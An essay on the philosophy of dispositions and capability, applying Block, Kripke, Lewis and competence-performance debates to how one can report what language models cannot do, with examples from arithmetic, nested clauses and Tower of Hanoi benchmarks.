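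The opposite case is a whole that can do what none of its parts can. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, describe a battery, a wire and a bulb socket that together are disposed to light any bulb screwed into the socket. They consider each part and each pair of parts, and argue that none has this disposition. The battery is disposed to produce current, the wire to conduct it and the socket to pass it on to a bulb. Without the wire, the battery and socket cannot light a bulb, though neither is faulty.

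This result depends on treating the wire as part of the system. One could instead treat it as a background condition and say that the battery and socket would light a bulb if someone connected them. The same choice arises with a model and its calculator. Barack and Jaegle go on to argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, never to the agent alone. The circuit illustrates that view but can't prove it, because a critic can draw the system's boundary elsewhere.

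### Whether this is still dispositional

A behaviourist's statement links inputs to outputs, while a role-based statement also posits inner states that cause one another. *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that the states of a computing machine are therefore "not mere behavioral dispositions". Each clause of the toy theory is still dispositional in the sense that it specifies what one state would cause. But these are dispositions of the system's parts, whereas the original question was about what the whole system would do.

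Sometimes a deficit can be described equally well as an unfilled role or as a disposition. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) describes a two-state machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In the first state, a dime buys a Coke, and a nickel buys nothing but moves the machine to the second state. In the second state, a nickel buys a Coke, a dime buys a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. Without its second state, the machine would take every nickel and give nothing in return. We can state that deficit without mentioning inner states, by saying that two nickels in a row produce no Coke. Anyone who sees a working machine respond differently to the first and second nickels can also infer that it has at least two states.

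The difference does matter for the adding machine. If the engineer removes the third switch instead of the second, the machine writes 5, the second switch comes on and stays on, and the answer is again 75. The two damaged machines give the same answers to all 8,100 sums, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which switch is missing, even though a different role is empty in each. "Nothing fills the second role" contains no mental words, so it meets the weak demand, but it is a stronger claim than any statement about what the machine would answer.

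### Too permissive or too human

Block argues that role-based theories are either too permissive, which he calls *liberalism*, or too human-centred, which he calls *chauvinism*.

Block illustrates the first fault with a tiny theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. We could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two inner states connected in the right way. It would satisfy the theory's definition of being in pain without feeling any. A functionalist will object that the theory is too short, so Block imagines one of any length. He has a billion people with radios each follow a simple rule, so that for an hour they reproduce the entire pattern of states in a human mind and control an artificial body. He doubts that this system would feel anything. He grants that such intuitions are unreliable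 and that a brain doesn't look likely to have feelings either, but he replies that we know brains can have them because we have both brains and feelings.

This objection is mainly about feeling, so it does little damage to statements about capability. The billion people would get 47 + 38 right whatever they feel as a group, if anything. Like Block's case against the capacity definition, the objection doesn't challenge the inference that a deficit report needs, which is that if a role is unfilled, something is missing.

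An empty role may show only that a system is unlike us, not that it has a deficit. Block raises a similar problem, which he calls chauvinism. One can make a theory less permissive by taking its roles from scientific psychology, but that psychology describes human beings. Block argues that such a theory would deny minds to Martians who behave as we do but work differently inside. Similarly, a model that looks up every sum in a correct table fills none of the three roles but adds perfectly. The formula for the damaged machine rightly excludes this model, because the formula's first half is false of it. But the formula gives the wrong result for a system that fills most of the human roles and compensates for the empty one in another way. A tester therefore has to show separately that the empty role makes the system perform worse.

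### A human parts list applied to language models

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on a list of human mental abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100, and comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

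| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The most striking result is that both models scored zero on all three parts of long-term memory storage, which cover linking unrelated items, keeping the gist of a story and reproducing something word for word. In the sample questions, the model has to recall the name of someone the user met yesterday, or an address from earlier in the day. These scores are for two particular models and may not hold for their successors.

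Memory storage is also the ability that is easiest to state without mental words. If a user gives the model an address in one session and asks for it in a later one, the model won't produce it unless someone supplies it again. Reasoning is much harder to state this way. Hendrycks and colleagues define it by problems that a system cannot solve using only previously learned habits, so whether a right answer counts depends on how the system reached it. GPT-4's scores are also puzzling, because it got zero for every part of reasoning, including deduction, yet half marks for algebra and for probability. Either those problems need little deduction, or a zero means "below the standard" rather than "absent".

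Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities because a system might use "compensatory strategies" to get through general tasks. This is close to looking for unfilled roles, but they list ten abilities without explaining how they combine to produce anything, as Cummins requires. The statistical method behind the list, factor analysis, groups test scores that rise and fall together across people. It identifies ways in which people differ, which need not correspond to components that do separate jobs.

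Which roles look empty also depends on how the list of abilities is divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities back to a version of the theory with sixteen, six of them physical or sensory. That version treats storage and retrieval as a single factor. If they were recombined, GPT-5 would score 4 out of 20 for long-term memory, which is poor, but the role would not look empty. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same human theory but leaves memory and speed out of its measure of generality because it assesses them elsewhere, so a model with no lasting memory would lose no points on that measure.

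Critics have mostly attacked the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would still collect 9 points from the pair, and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with geometric means, which multiply scores together so that strength in one area cannot make up for a zero in another. GPT-5's four working-memory scores, as percentages, are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8 and their geometric mean is 1.9. (A true zero would make it exactly 0, so the calculation must replace zeros with a very small number.)

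The two averages resemble Lewis's two readings. Multiplying is like the strict reading, on which one empty role cancels all the filled ones, and adding is like near-realisation, on which the filled roles still count. Neither total identifies a deficit, since a score of 57 is compatible with a zero in almost any row of the table. A user needs the row itself to know not to expect the model to recall yesterday's address.

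Reynolds also says that many current models rely on huge context windows (the text a model can take in at once) or on external retrieval "to fake persistence". On a role-based account, it isn't obvious that this is fake. Suppose the *harness*, the software that feeds a model its inputs and gives it tools, saves the address to a file and adds the file to the next day's prompt. Receiving the address then creates a record that causes the right answer a day later, which is what the role requires. Block remarks that whoever specifies the system also specifies what counts as its input. If the system is the model alone, the file is input and the zero stands, but if the system includes the harness, something fills the role, at least for addresses. A file may work less well for a procedure that the user has corrected several times over a week, so a tester would have to check that separately.

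## The standard a deficit falls short of

One lists the notes missing from the quartet by comparing what the three remaining players would play with a score. If the score were one of the existing pieces for two violins and a cello, the same players would leave nothing out. The group's roster is a separate standard and can give a different result. When no piece on the program has a viola part, the group is one member short by the roster but plays every note in the score.

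The earlier definition of "cannot" also relied on a standard, because it referred to questions answered *correctly*. The model that drops the carry gets 45% of the two-digit sums wrong if the standard is addition, but gets all of them right if the standard is "add, then subtract ten whenever the units digits total ten or more". The share of right answers, $p$, therefore depends on a standard $g$, which fixes the right answer to each question.

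Any system that always gives the same answer to the same question gets everything right under at least one standard, namely the function it computes. No such system would have a deficit if the standard had to come from its own dispositions.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke developed a famous argument along these lines in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which presents Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules as they struck Kripke. His subject was what people mean by their words. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

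$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the speaker has done fits both addition and the sceptic's alternative function. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 make 125 and doesn't question her memory. He asks what fact about her made "plus" stand for addition, and he lets her cite any fact, including facts about her mind.

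A speaker might say that she meant addition by "plus" because she was disposed to answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57. Kripke's first objection is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished hearing them, so she has no disposition to add them. A function that matches addition for every pair she could handle and gives 5 for the rest fits her dispositions just as well as addition does.

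Kripke also objects that the dispositional view can't allow for systematic error. Suppose someone is disposed to answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would normally say that she means addition and keeps making a mistake. But if her answers determine what she means, she means some other function and is computing it correctly.

Kripke thought that almost all the objections to dispositional accounts of meaning came down to normativity. A speaker's dispositions concern what she *would* say, but what she meant by "plus" determines what she *ought* to say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), several philosophers deny that meaning creates such obligations, though most accept that a word has correct and incorrect uses. Reporting a deficit requires only the weaker claim that there are correct and incorrect uses, since one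 can compare an answer with a standard without holding that the system had a duty to meet it.

Finitude is the least troublesome of these objections for deficits, because a tester can choose a finite range of questions. For the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, addition sets the same standard as a function that differs from it only for numbers with a trillion digits. An unlimited range would be a poor choice, because under the standard "all products" every computer ever built has a deficit. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) describes a 1984 lecture in which Kripke explained that a machine with bounded storage can't multiply every pair of numbers. Systematic error is a more serious problem, because many of the deficits people want to report are systematic errors.

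### A faulty adder or a faultless clipper

Suppose a model, M, adds correctly when both numbers have at most four digits. When either is longer, M drops all but the last four digits of each number and adds what remains. Given 12,345 + 20,006, it returns 2,351 (2,345 + 6) instead of 32,351. Call the function that M computes *clipped addition*.

If the standard is addition, M gets every pair of numbers from 0 to 9,999 right. For pairs from 0 to 99,999, it is right only when both numbers are below 10,000, which is 1% of pairs. If the standard is clipped addition, M gets every pair right in both ranges.

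Burgess takes Kripke's central point to be that "is malfunctioning" doesn't express a physical property of an object. A machine malfunctions only *as an implementation of* some program. M, which we would naturally say breaks down at the fifth digit, malfunctions as an implementation of addition but works perfectly as an implementation of clipped addition. Both may be physical facts about M, but they don't determine which program M is supposed to implement. We rarely notice this with a calculator because it didn't, in Kripke's phrase, fall from the sky, and its designers had definite intentions.

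Examining M's internal parts would not settle the matter either, because on Cummins's account a part has a function only relative to the capacity of the whole system that we choose to explain.

Even so, the deficit report "M gives the wrong sum for 99% of pairs in the longer range" is as objective as a statement about solubility. Kripke's sceptic challenges a stronger claim, that M is really an adder and that 2,351 is therefore a mistake by M's own standard. People who say that a model is trying to add and failing are making that claim.

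### Attempts to find the standard in the dispositions

A dispositionalist might say that M is an adder because it would give correct sums under ideal conditions. Kripke considered this reply in the case of people and thought it failed however one described the conditions. If the condition is that a person has enough extra brain matter to handle enormous numbers, nobody knows what she would say, and she might go insane. If the condition is that she can carry out her intentions about those numbers, the definition includes a mental word and assumes that she intends to add.

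Blackburn (1984) replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that will never arise. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Boghossian's answer that the glass could be physically the same on Alpha Centauri, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to become world champion.

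Engineers can at least try out many of the proposed conditions on a language model. But one prompt might get M to give true sums by working through the columns one at a time, while another that spelled out Kripke's definition might get it to answer 5 to 68 + 57. Anyone who calls the first prompt ideal and the second a distortion has already chosen addition as the standard. Buechner (2011) argues in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* that the same problem arises for computers in general, because we have to idealise a machine's behaviour to say which function it computes, but we have to know the function before we can idealise. This version of the reply contains no mental words, but it assumes the standard it was meant to supply.

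Another reply is that addition is simpler than its rivals. Lewis argued in 1983 that to add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". He thought that some properties and functions are more natural than others regardless of what anyone thinks, so his reply contains no hidden mental term. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke, as Burgess reports, warned that a human measure of simplicity would itself need interpreting, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt about that measure.

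The simplicity reply also gives the wrong result for M, because Lewis's rule selects the most natural function among those that fit the behaviour, and addition doesn't fit M's behaviour. Clipped addition does, so under this rule M has no deficit. We could relax the rule to select a simpler function that fits poorly, but then someone has to decide how poor a fit to accept. If the rule is lenient enough, it might select "always answer 0", and M would count as a very bad implementation of that function.

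Jared Warren's 2020 defence of dispositionalism is more careful. According to the Stanford entry, Warren holds that someone means addition if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals in the air, is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of answers that aren't the sum to answers that are tends towards zero as she faces more questions. Warren maintains that none of this is "semantic or intentional".

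The entry objects that she could have this disposition and still mean a quus-like function, in which case her sums would be errors. Only a clause saying that she means addition would rule this out. Warren could fairly reply that this can't happen on his theory, because meaning addition consists in having the disposition.

But his theory also implies that nobody who means addition can get a fixed share of sums wrong in normal situations. For a machine, one can replace "cognitive functioning" with a list such as "the server is running and the parameters loaded without errors", which contains no mental words. M still clips long numbers under those conditions. If one question in a hundred contains a long number, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones will settle near 1 to 99 instead of tending to zero, so M isn't an adder on his theory. Without the stability requirement, M would be an adder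 as long as its users mostly asked for short sums, but would stop being one if they started asking for long ones.

### Standards from outside the system

The obvious standard for an artefact is what its designers intended. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on the car because the manufacturers put them there to remove water. "M falls short of what its designers intended" ascribes no state of mind to M, so it meets the weak demand. It fails the middle demand because its success condition includes a mental word, "intended", which applies to the designers. The relevant intention may also not exist. A calculator's designers have to decide how many digits it will handle, but the designers of a general-purpose language model may never have thought about five-digit sums. Users' intentions would fill the gap, but they are just as mental, and different users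 want different things.

The training objective is a more promising source for anyone who wants to avoid mental words. In the first stage of training, a program adjusts a language model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are the successive words of the training text and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next word. This formula contains no mental words, but it treats the errors in the text as part of the standard. If "47 + 38 =" continues with 75 in 60% of cases and with 85 in the rest, a model does best by giving 75 a probability of 0.6. A model that was certain of 85 would do worse. And if the text contained no sums with numbers above 9,999, addition and clipped addition would do equally well, so the objective could not determine which was the standard. Later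 stages of training often use people's ratings of the model's answers, and the standard then depends on what the raters like or believe.

A third possibility comes from biology. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Larry Wright's 1973 article with reorienting the debate about what functions are. On the view that developed from that article, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. In a standard formulation from Buller, a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in evolutionary history, the trait was selected over alternatives because it had produced that effect.

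Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, used this idea to answer Kripke. Male hoverflies chase females by following a rule that depends on the angular velocity of the female's image. An invented "quoverfly" rule is identical except that the fly must destroy itself if the angular velocity falls within a small range that has never occurred. Both rules fit every successful chase. But the flies' ancestors did not catch females *because* their behaviour matched the quoverfly rule, so following it is not one of their biological purposes (Millikan, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, 2011). The notes apply the same reasoning to quus.

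"Purpose" here refers to a history of selection, so the account applies to hoverflies without mental words. Burgess doubts that such a history gives anything a purpose. He thinks Darwinians can say that the heart moves blood around the body, but not that it is *for* doing so. Even if he is wrong, the account is hard to apply to M, because Millikan explicitly requires selection over alternatives, as Buller points out, and the usual training method makes small changes to a single model.

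M also differs from the hoverfly in that clipping may have been part of how M worked throughout its training, whereas the extra clause in the quoverfly rule never affected any fly. M may always have used only the last four digits of each number, which would have been enough to get every short sum right. If so, its history supports "M's function is to add the last four digits" at least as well as "M's function is to add".

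Human performance is another common standard. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence without mentioning knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a "normative standard of success" under ideal conditions. They accept that researchers have to start by comparing models with people, but don't think a model must resemble people to be competent.

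Human scores can be stated without mental words, but they set only the share of right answers that counts as reliable ($r$), not which answers are right ($g$). If people's answers also determined $g$, any mistake that most people made would become correct. In their example, Millière and Rathkopf judge models by addition itself rather than by how people add. They say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new cases, while a model with a general algorithm could be, even if the algorithm were unlike the way people add.

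A written task specification, such as "given two whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, output the digits of their sum", supplies $g$ directly. *Language as Social Software* approaches the plus-quus puzzle through computer science, including the theory of program correctness, in which a program is correct only relative to a specification.

A sceptic can still ask what "sum" means in the specification. On a finite range, the tester can replace the word with a table of questions and answers, and compare M's output with the table without any view about what the digits mean. Writing the specification and correcting any misprints in the table still depend on people who mean addition by "sum", but the finished statement of the deficit doesn't mention them. A shop whose bills never reach 10,000 could use the shorter range and report that M has no deficit, while an auditor who used the longer range would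 report that M fails 99% of the time. Both reports are true if each specifies its range.

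## Telling a missing capability from a blocked one

M gives the wrong sum for 99% of pairs in the longer range, but we can't tell from that error rate whether M lacks the capability to add long numbers or has it but is blocked from using it. The difference matters especially for safety, because a system that lacks a dangerous capability won't gain it until someone retrains it, whereas a blocked capability may appear as soon as a user changes the prompt.

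### When a test misleads

Most philosophers once took a disposition to be simply a matter of what a test would show. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), states this *simple conditional analysis* before rejecting it:

$$x \text{ is disposed at } t \text{ to give response } a \text{ to stimulus } q \iff \text{if } x \text{ underwent } q \text{ at } t,\ x \text{ would give } a$$

In 1994, C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the conditional analysis of dispositions. Call a wire live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin connects a dead wire to an *electro-fink*, a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The analysis counts the wire as live because it would conduct if touched, but the wire is dead. On its reverse cycle, the device makes a live wire go dead at the first touch, so the analysis counts a live wire as dead.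 A disposition is *finkish* if testing for it would make it vanish. A fast circuit breaker can work as a reverse-cycle electro-fink.

A model can also gain or lose an ability at the moment it is tested. Engineers can store a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, separately from the main model and load it when a task needs it. Suppose the harness loads an arithmetic adapter whenever a message contains a plus sign. The model then gets every sum right, although it could not add before the message arrived. If the harness instead unloads the adapter whenever a message contains a plus sign, a tester will conclude that the model can't add, although it could until the message arrived. Lewis also describes a glass that, when struck, would lose one structure that makes it breakable and gain another. A service resembles this glass if it passes every sum to a second model that adds as well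 as the first. The score then measures how well the service adds, but it is no evidence about the model named in the report.

*Masks*, which some philosophers call antidotes, leave the disposition in place and block its effect. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, though the glass hasn't changed. An output limit can mask a model's capability to add by cutting off the answer 32,351 after the second digit.

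A *mimic* produces the response associated with a disposition in something that lacks the disposition. In one example, a character called the Hater of Styrofoam hears someone strike a styrofoam dish and tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, but few people would call it fragile. Stored answers can similarly let a model pass a test without having the capability being tested. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cite evidence that GPT-4's training text contained solutions to problems from the programming contest Codeforces, and that the model did much worse on problems whose solutions were not there.

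Whether a mimic matters depends on the capability. Lewis points out that we call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by disabling the body's defences, so that other infections cause the death. Lethal things can kill by any route, unlike fragile things, which have to break by a fairly direct process. Someone who asks whether a system can give strangers the recipe for a poison has no reason to care whether the recipe was stored or worked out. Someone who wants new programs written does care, and can specify this without mental words by counting only successes on problems whose solutions were not in the training text.

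### What to hold fixed

A struck glass breaks partly because of its structure, and a finkishly fragile glass would lose that structure too soon. Lewis therefore asks what would happen if the glass were struck and kept it. With $K$ for such a property, and slightly simplified, his repaired analysis is that $x$ is disposed at $t$ to give response $a$ to stimulus $q$ if and only if

$$x \text{ has an intrinsic property } K \text{ at } t \text{ such that, if } x \text{ underwent } q \text{ and kept } K \text{ long enough, } q \text{ and } K \text{ would jointly cause } a$$

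The full version adds that $K$ must include everything the thing itself contributes to the cause. Otherwise, a glass that acquired half its breakable structure at the moment of impact would count as fragile beforehand.

"Intrinsic" matters because Lewis holds that perfect duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line and will cast a protective spell if anything strikes it. The glass is still as fragile as its unprotected duplicates. Perfect duplicates of language models are routine, unlike the imaginary ones of glasses, because anyone who has the parameters can copy the file. A tester who suspects a fink can run the copy without the surrounding software, and if the copy adds, the original could add too.

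Lewis's other example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition responsible belongs to the brother. Similarly, when a model passes its sums to a calculator, the disposition responsible for the correct answers belongs to the calculator, unless the tester has decided to count the two as one system.

Martin warned against rescuing the simple analysis by adding "other things being equal". The natural answer to which things must stay equal is the object's dispositions, which makes the analysis circular. Lewis avoids this by holding fixed a particular property, $K$. Holding fixed the object's whole intrinsic character would be too much, because a struck glass that didn't bend or vibrate at all would not break. Likewise, a model's parameters can serve as $K$, but its activations, the numbers it computes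 afresh for each input, must change for it to produce an answer.

This repair doesn't handle masks, as Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, and others have objected. The wrapped glass keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break. Lewis answers by writing the mask's absence into the stimulus, so that a poison is something that kills if a person takes it *without the antidote*. He suspects that the choice between this and talk of masking is only book-keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) replies that the choice has consequences. If dispositions are intrinsic, the wrapped glass must be disposed to break when struck, because an unwrapped duplicate plainly is.

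Lewis's approach is good enough for many deficit reports. The encyclopedia distinguishes *conventional* dispositions such as fragility, whose names don't specify the stimulus or the response, from *canonical* ones, which state both. "M returns the wrong sum for most pairs of five-digit numbers when the prompt contains only the sum and the output limit is ten tokens" is canonical. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes as a unit.) This report can be true whether or not something is masking a further capability. Shortening it to "M cannot add long numbers" causes a problem because it leaves out the conditions on the prompt and output.

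### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), argue that even analyses built to avoid finks and masks face five further problems. In one, called the Achilles' heel, a solid block might shatter if struck at exactly one spot and angle, yet not be fragile. Another is that one glass can be more fragile than another, whereas a conditional is simply true or false. They propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs, with each case specifying everything that could affect the result. Packing material then poses little problem for the account, since the glass would still break in most cases where something strikes it.

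For a model test, one can write the proposal as

$$\sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}} w(B)\,p(S,B) \ge k$$

where $w(B)$ is the weight of a set of background conditions, the weights add up to 1, and $k$ is the suitable proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are infinitely many ways to strike a glass and no obvious way to compare the sizes of infinite sets. Prompts are easier in this respect, because a model can read only so much text at once and the number of possible prompts is finite. But almost all of them are gibberish, so equal weights would be useless. If the weights instead reflect how often people send each prompt, the model can gain or lose the disposition when its users change.

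The proposal also measures something different from capability as defined here. Suppose a model gets 99% of sums right under one prompt in a thousand and none under the others. With equal weights, its average accuracy is about 0.001, so the proposal implies that it isn't disposed to add correctly. By the definition used here, it can add, because one admissible set of conditions is enough. A shopkeeper who will type whatever comes to mind needs to know the average, but someone guarding against misuse needs to know the best case, because an attacker can search for the one prompt that works.

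*A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concludes that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily. Testers don't need such an account if they can find out, case by case, what is blocking a response.

### Performance and competence

Linguists describe a kind of masking with Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between *competence*, a speaker's underlying capacity, and *performance*, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Hardt, in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, quotes an example Chomsky and his colleagues used: "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt." Most readers lose track, but by the rules of English the sentence means that the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat and the rat ate the malt. Chomsky held that the sentence is perfectly grammatical and that limits of short-term memory make it hard to understand.

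Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a computational capacity, not a kind of knowledge, so the term meets the weak demand. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task. They argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models only when the models do well. Researchers then ask whether the model has merely memorised the answers, but when a model does badly, they tend to conclude that it lacks the competence. Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit *auxiliary oversight*.

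Millière and Buckner agree that a system can fail despite having a competence and succeed without it, but they warn that anyone can protect a claim of competence by inventing a performance limit. The limit therefore needs independent evidence, which linguists have rarely supplied even for people. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstruction in language models, each of which testers can look for.

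### Demands that have nothing to do with the capability

A tester can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", ask which is the better English sentence, and tell it to answer 1 or 2. Alternatively, the tester can ask nothing and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences as pieces of text. The model then passes if

$$\log p(\text{every child has studied}) > \log p(\text{every child have studied})$$

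According to Millière and Rathkopf, Hu and Frank (2024) found that measuring a model's probabilities directly and asking it questions about grammar gave different results across model sizes and datasets, and that the direct measurements often gave better results. Hu and Frank concluded that answering questions about grammar is an extra demand, which can hide a model's sensitivity to grammar.

Both tests are exact and neither uses a mental word. Carnap said that anyone who ties one term to two tests is predicting that the tests will agree, and here they don't. Millière and Rathkopf prefer the probabilities because judging sentences is separate from tracking grammar. That seems right for a linguist, but an editor who wants a program to point out mistakes needs it to answer the question, and a model that fails to do so has a deficit whatever its probabilities are. Van Duijn, van der Meer and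 colleagues make the same point in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) about tests of whether a model can track a character's false belief. A model that has had only the first stage of training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still give the right continuation the higher probability.

Comparisons between models and people can mislead if the people get more help. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than any the people had seen.

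Hardt tested nested clauses again in late 2024, with 200 sentences for each setting. At the first level, the model read "The teacher the student saw is happy" and had to answer "Who saw who?" At the fourth level, four clauses were nested inside one another, and the question was about the innermost one. The prompts contained either no worked examples or five.

| Model | Level 1, no examples | Level 1, five examples | Level 4, no examples | Level 4, five examples |
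|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 76% | 45.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 100% | 4.5% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 19.5% | 84.5% |

Without the examples, GPT-4 would have seemed unable to interpret four nested clauses. But the same five examples made the larger Llama model much worse, so no single prompt is best for every model. The smaller Llama model's scores are hard to interpret because Hardt counted only exact matches, and the model may have been putting its answers in the wrong form. Adding more examples doesn't steadily improve performance. On a harder question about the second innermost clause, GPT-4's score rose from 0% with no examples to 84% with 25, then fell to 69% with 30.

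Hardt thinks the examples help the model interpret the task and so reveal a competence it already had. A sceptic will say the examples taught the model the task. This experiment can't show which is right, because the worked examples always had the same depth as the test sentence. A better test would use examples with a single nested clause. If the model then succeeded at level 4, it could not have picked up the pattern for deep sentences from the prompt.

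A dispute about letter-string puzzles follows the same pattern. If ABC becomes ABE, the last letter has moved on two places, so MNO becomes MNQ. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) found that language models could match or surpass the average person at such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then shuffled the alphabet. If the order were D, P, K, S, B, T, F, M, DPK would become DPB and SBT would become SBM. The models did worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took to show that they lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and his colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run a computer program.

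One can test the counting explanation without deciding what an analogy is, by asking the model only which letter comes two places after K in the shuffled order and repeating this for many letters. If it is right about as often as it solves the puzzles, bad counting may account for the failures. If it counts correctly 95% of the time but solves only half the puzzles, something else is wrong. Letting the model run programs is a weaker check, since a program can do the rest of the puzzle as well as the counting. These results come from 2023 and 2024 models. Newer models that write out long workings before they answer can use them to count, so the old failures are a poor guide to how newer models perform.

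### Too little room to compute

A language model that has to answer immediately processes the question in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Millière and Rathkopf report theoretical work showing that many step-by-step problems can't be solved in one such pass. Each additional token the model writes gives it another pass, which is why asking for intermediate steps can turn failure into success. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, have extra training that makes them better at using these steps. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that allowing more "thinking" tokens raised scores on difficult mathematics and science questions.

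Geiping and colleagues (2025) produced a similar effect without any extra text, using an experimental model that can repeat its internal steps. One test sentence was about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions, the model gave a higher probability to "jars" than to "glow sticks", but after more repetitions the order reversed. The question and the parameters stayed the same, so the reversal depended only on the number of repetitions.

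The best-known recent dispute of this kind began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to list them all. They did well with a few disks, but their success rate was close to zero by ten disks. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Near the size at which their success rate collapsed, the models also used fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left.

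Alex Lawsen replied the same month, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the output limit was to blame. He found that several models could write a short program to print the solution for fifteen disks. He also pointed out that some of the test's River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat with rules about who may be left with whom, were impossible. A boat with three seats can get no more than five pairs across, but the test included puzzles with six or more.

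The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive where it applies. No sequence of moves counts as correct, so every system scores zero and the score reveals nothing about any of them. The objection about output explains less. The limit was 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, the list for ten disks takes around 10,000, and the limit makes the task impossible only from thirteen disks upwards. Writing the program is also a different task from listing the moves, and since that program appears in countless textbooks, it may be a mimic. (Some models broke off with a remark that the list was getting too long, which raises the separate issue of trying.)

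But the collapse may be less dramatic than it looks. If a model has an independent 1% chance of getting each move wrong, it will produce a perfect list 28% of the time for seven disks, 8% for eight and almost never for ten. "Gets about 1% of moves wrong" would then describe the deficit better than "cannot solve puzzles with more than eight disks". It would also imply that the model would succeed if a program caught and corrected its illegal moves.

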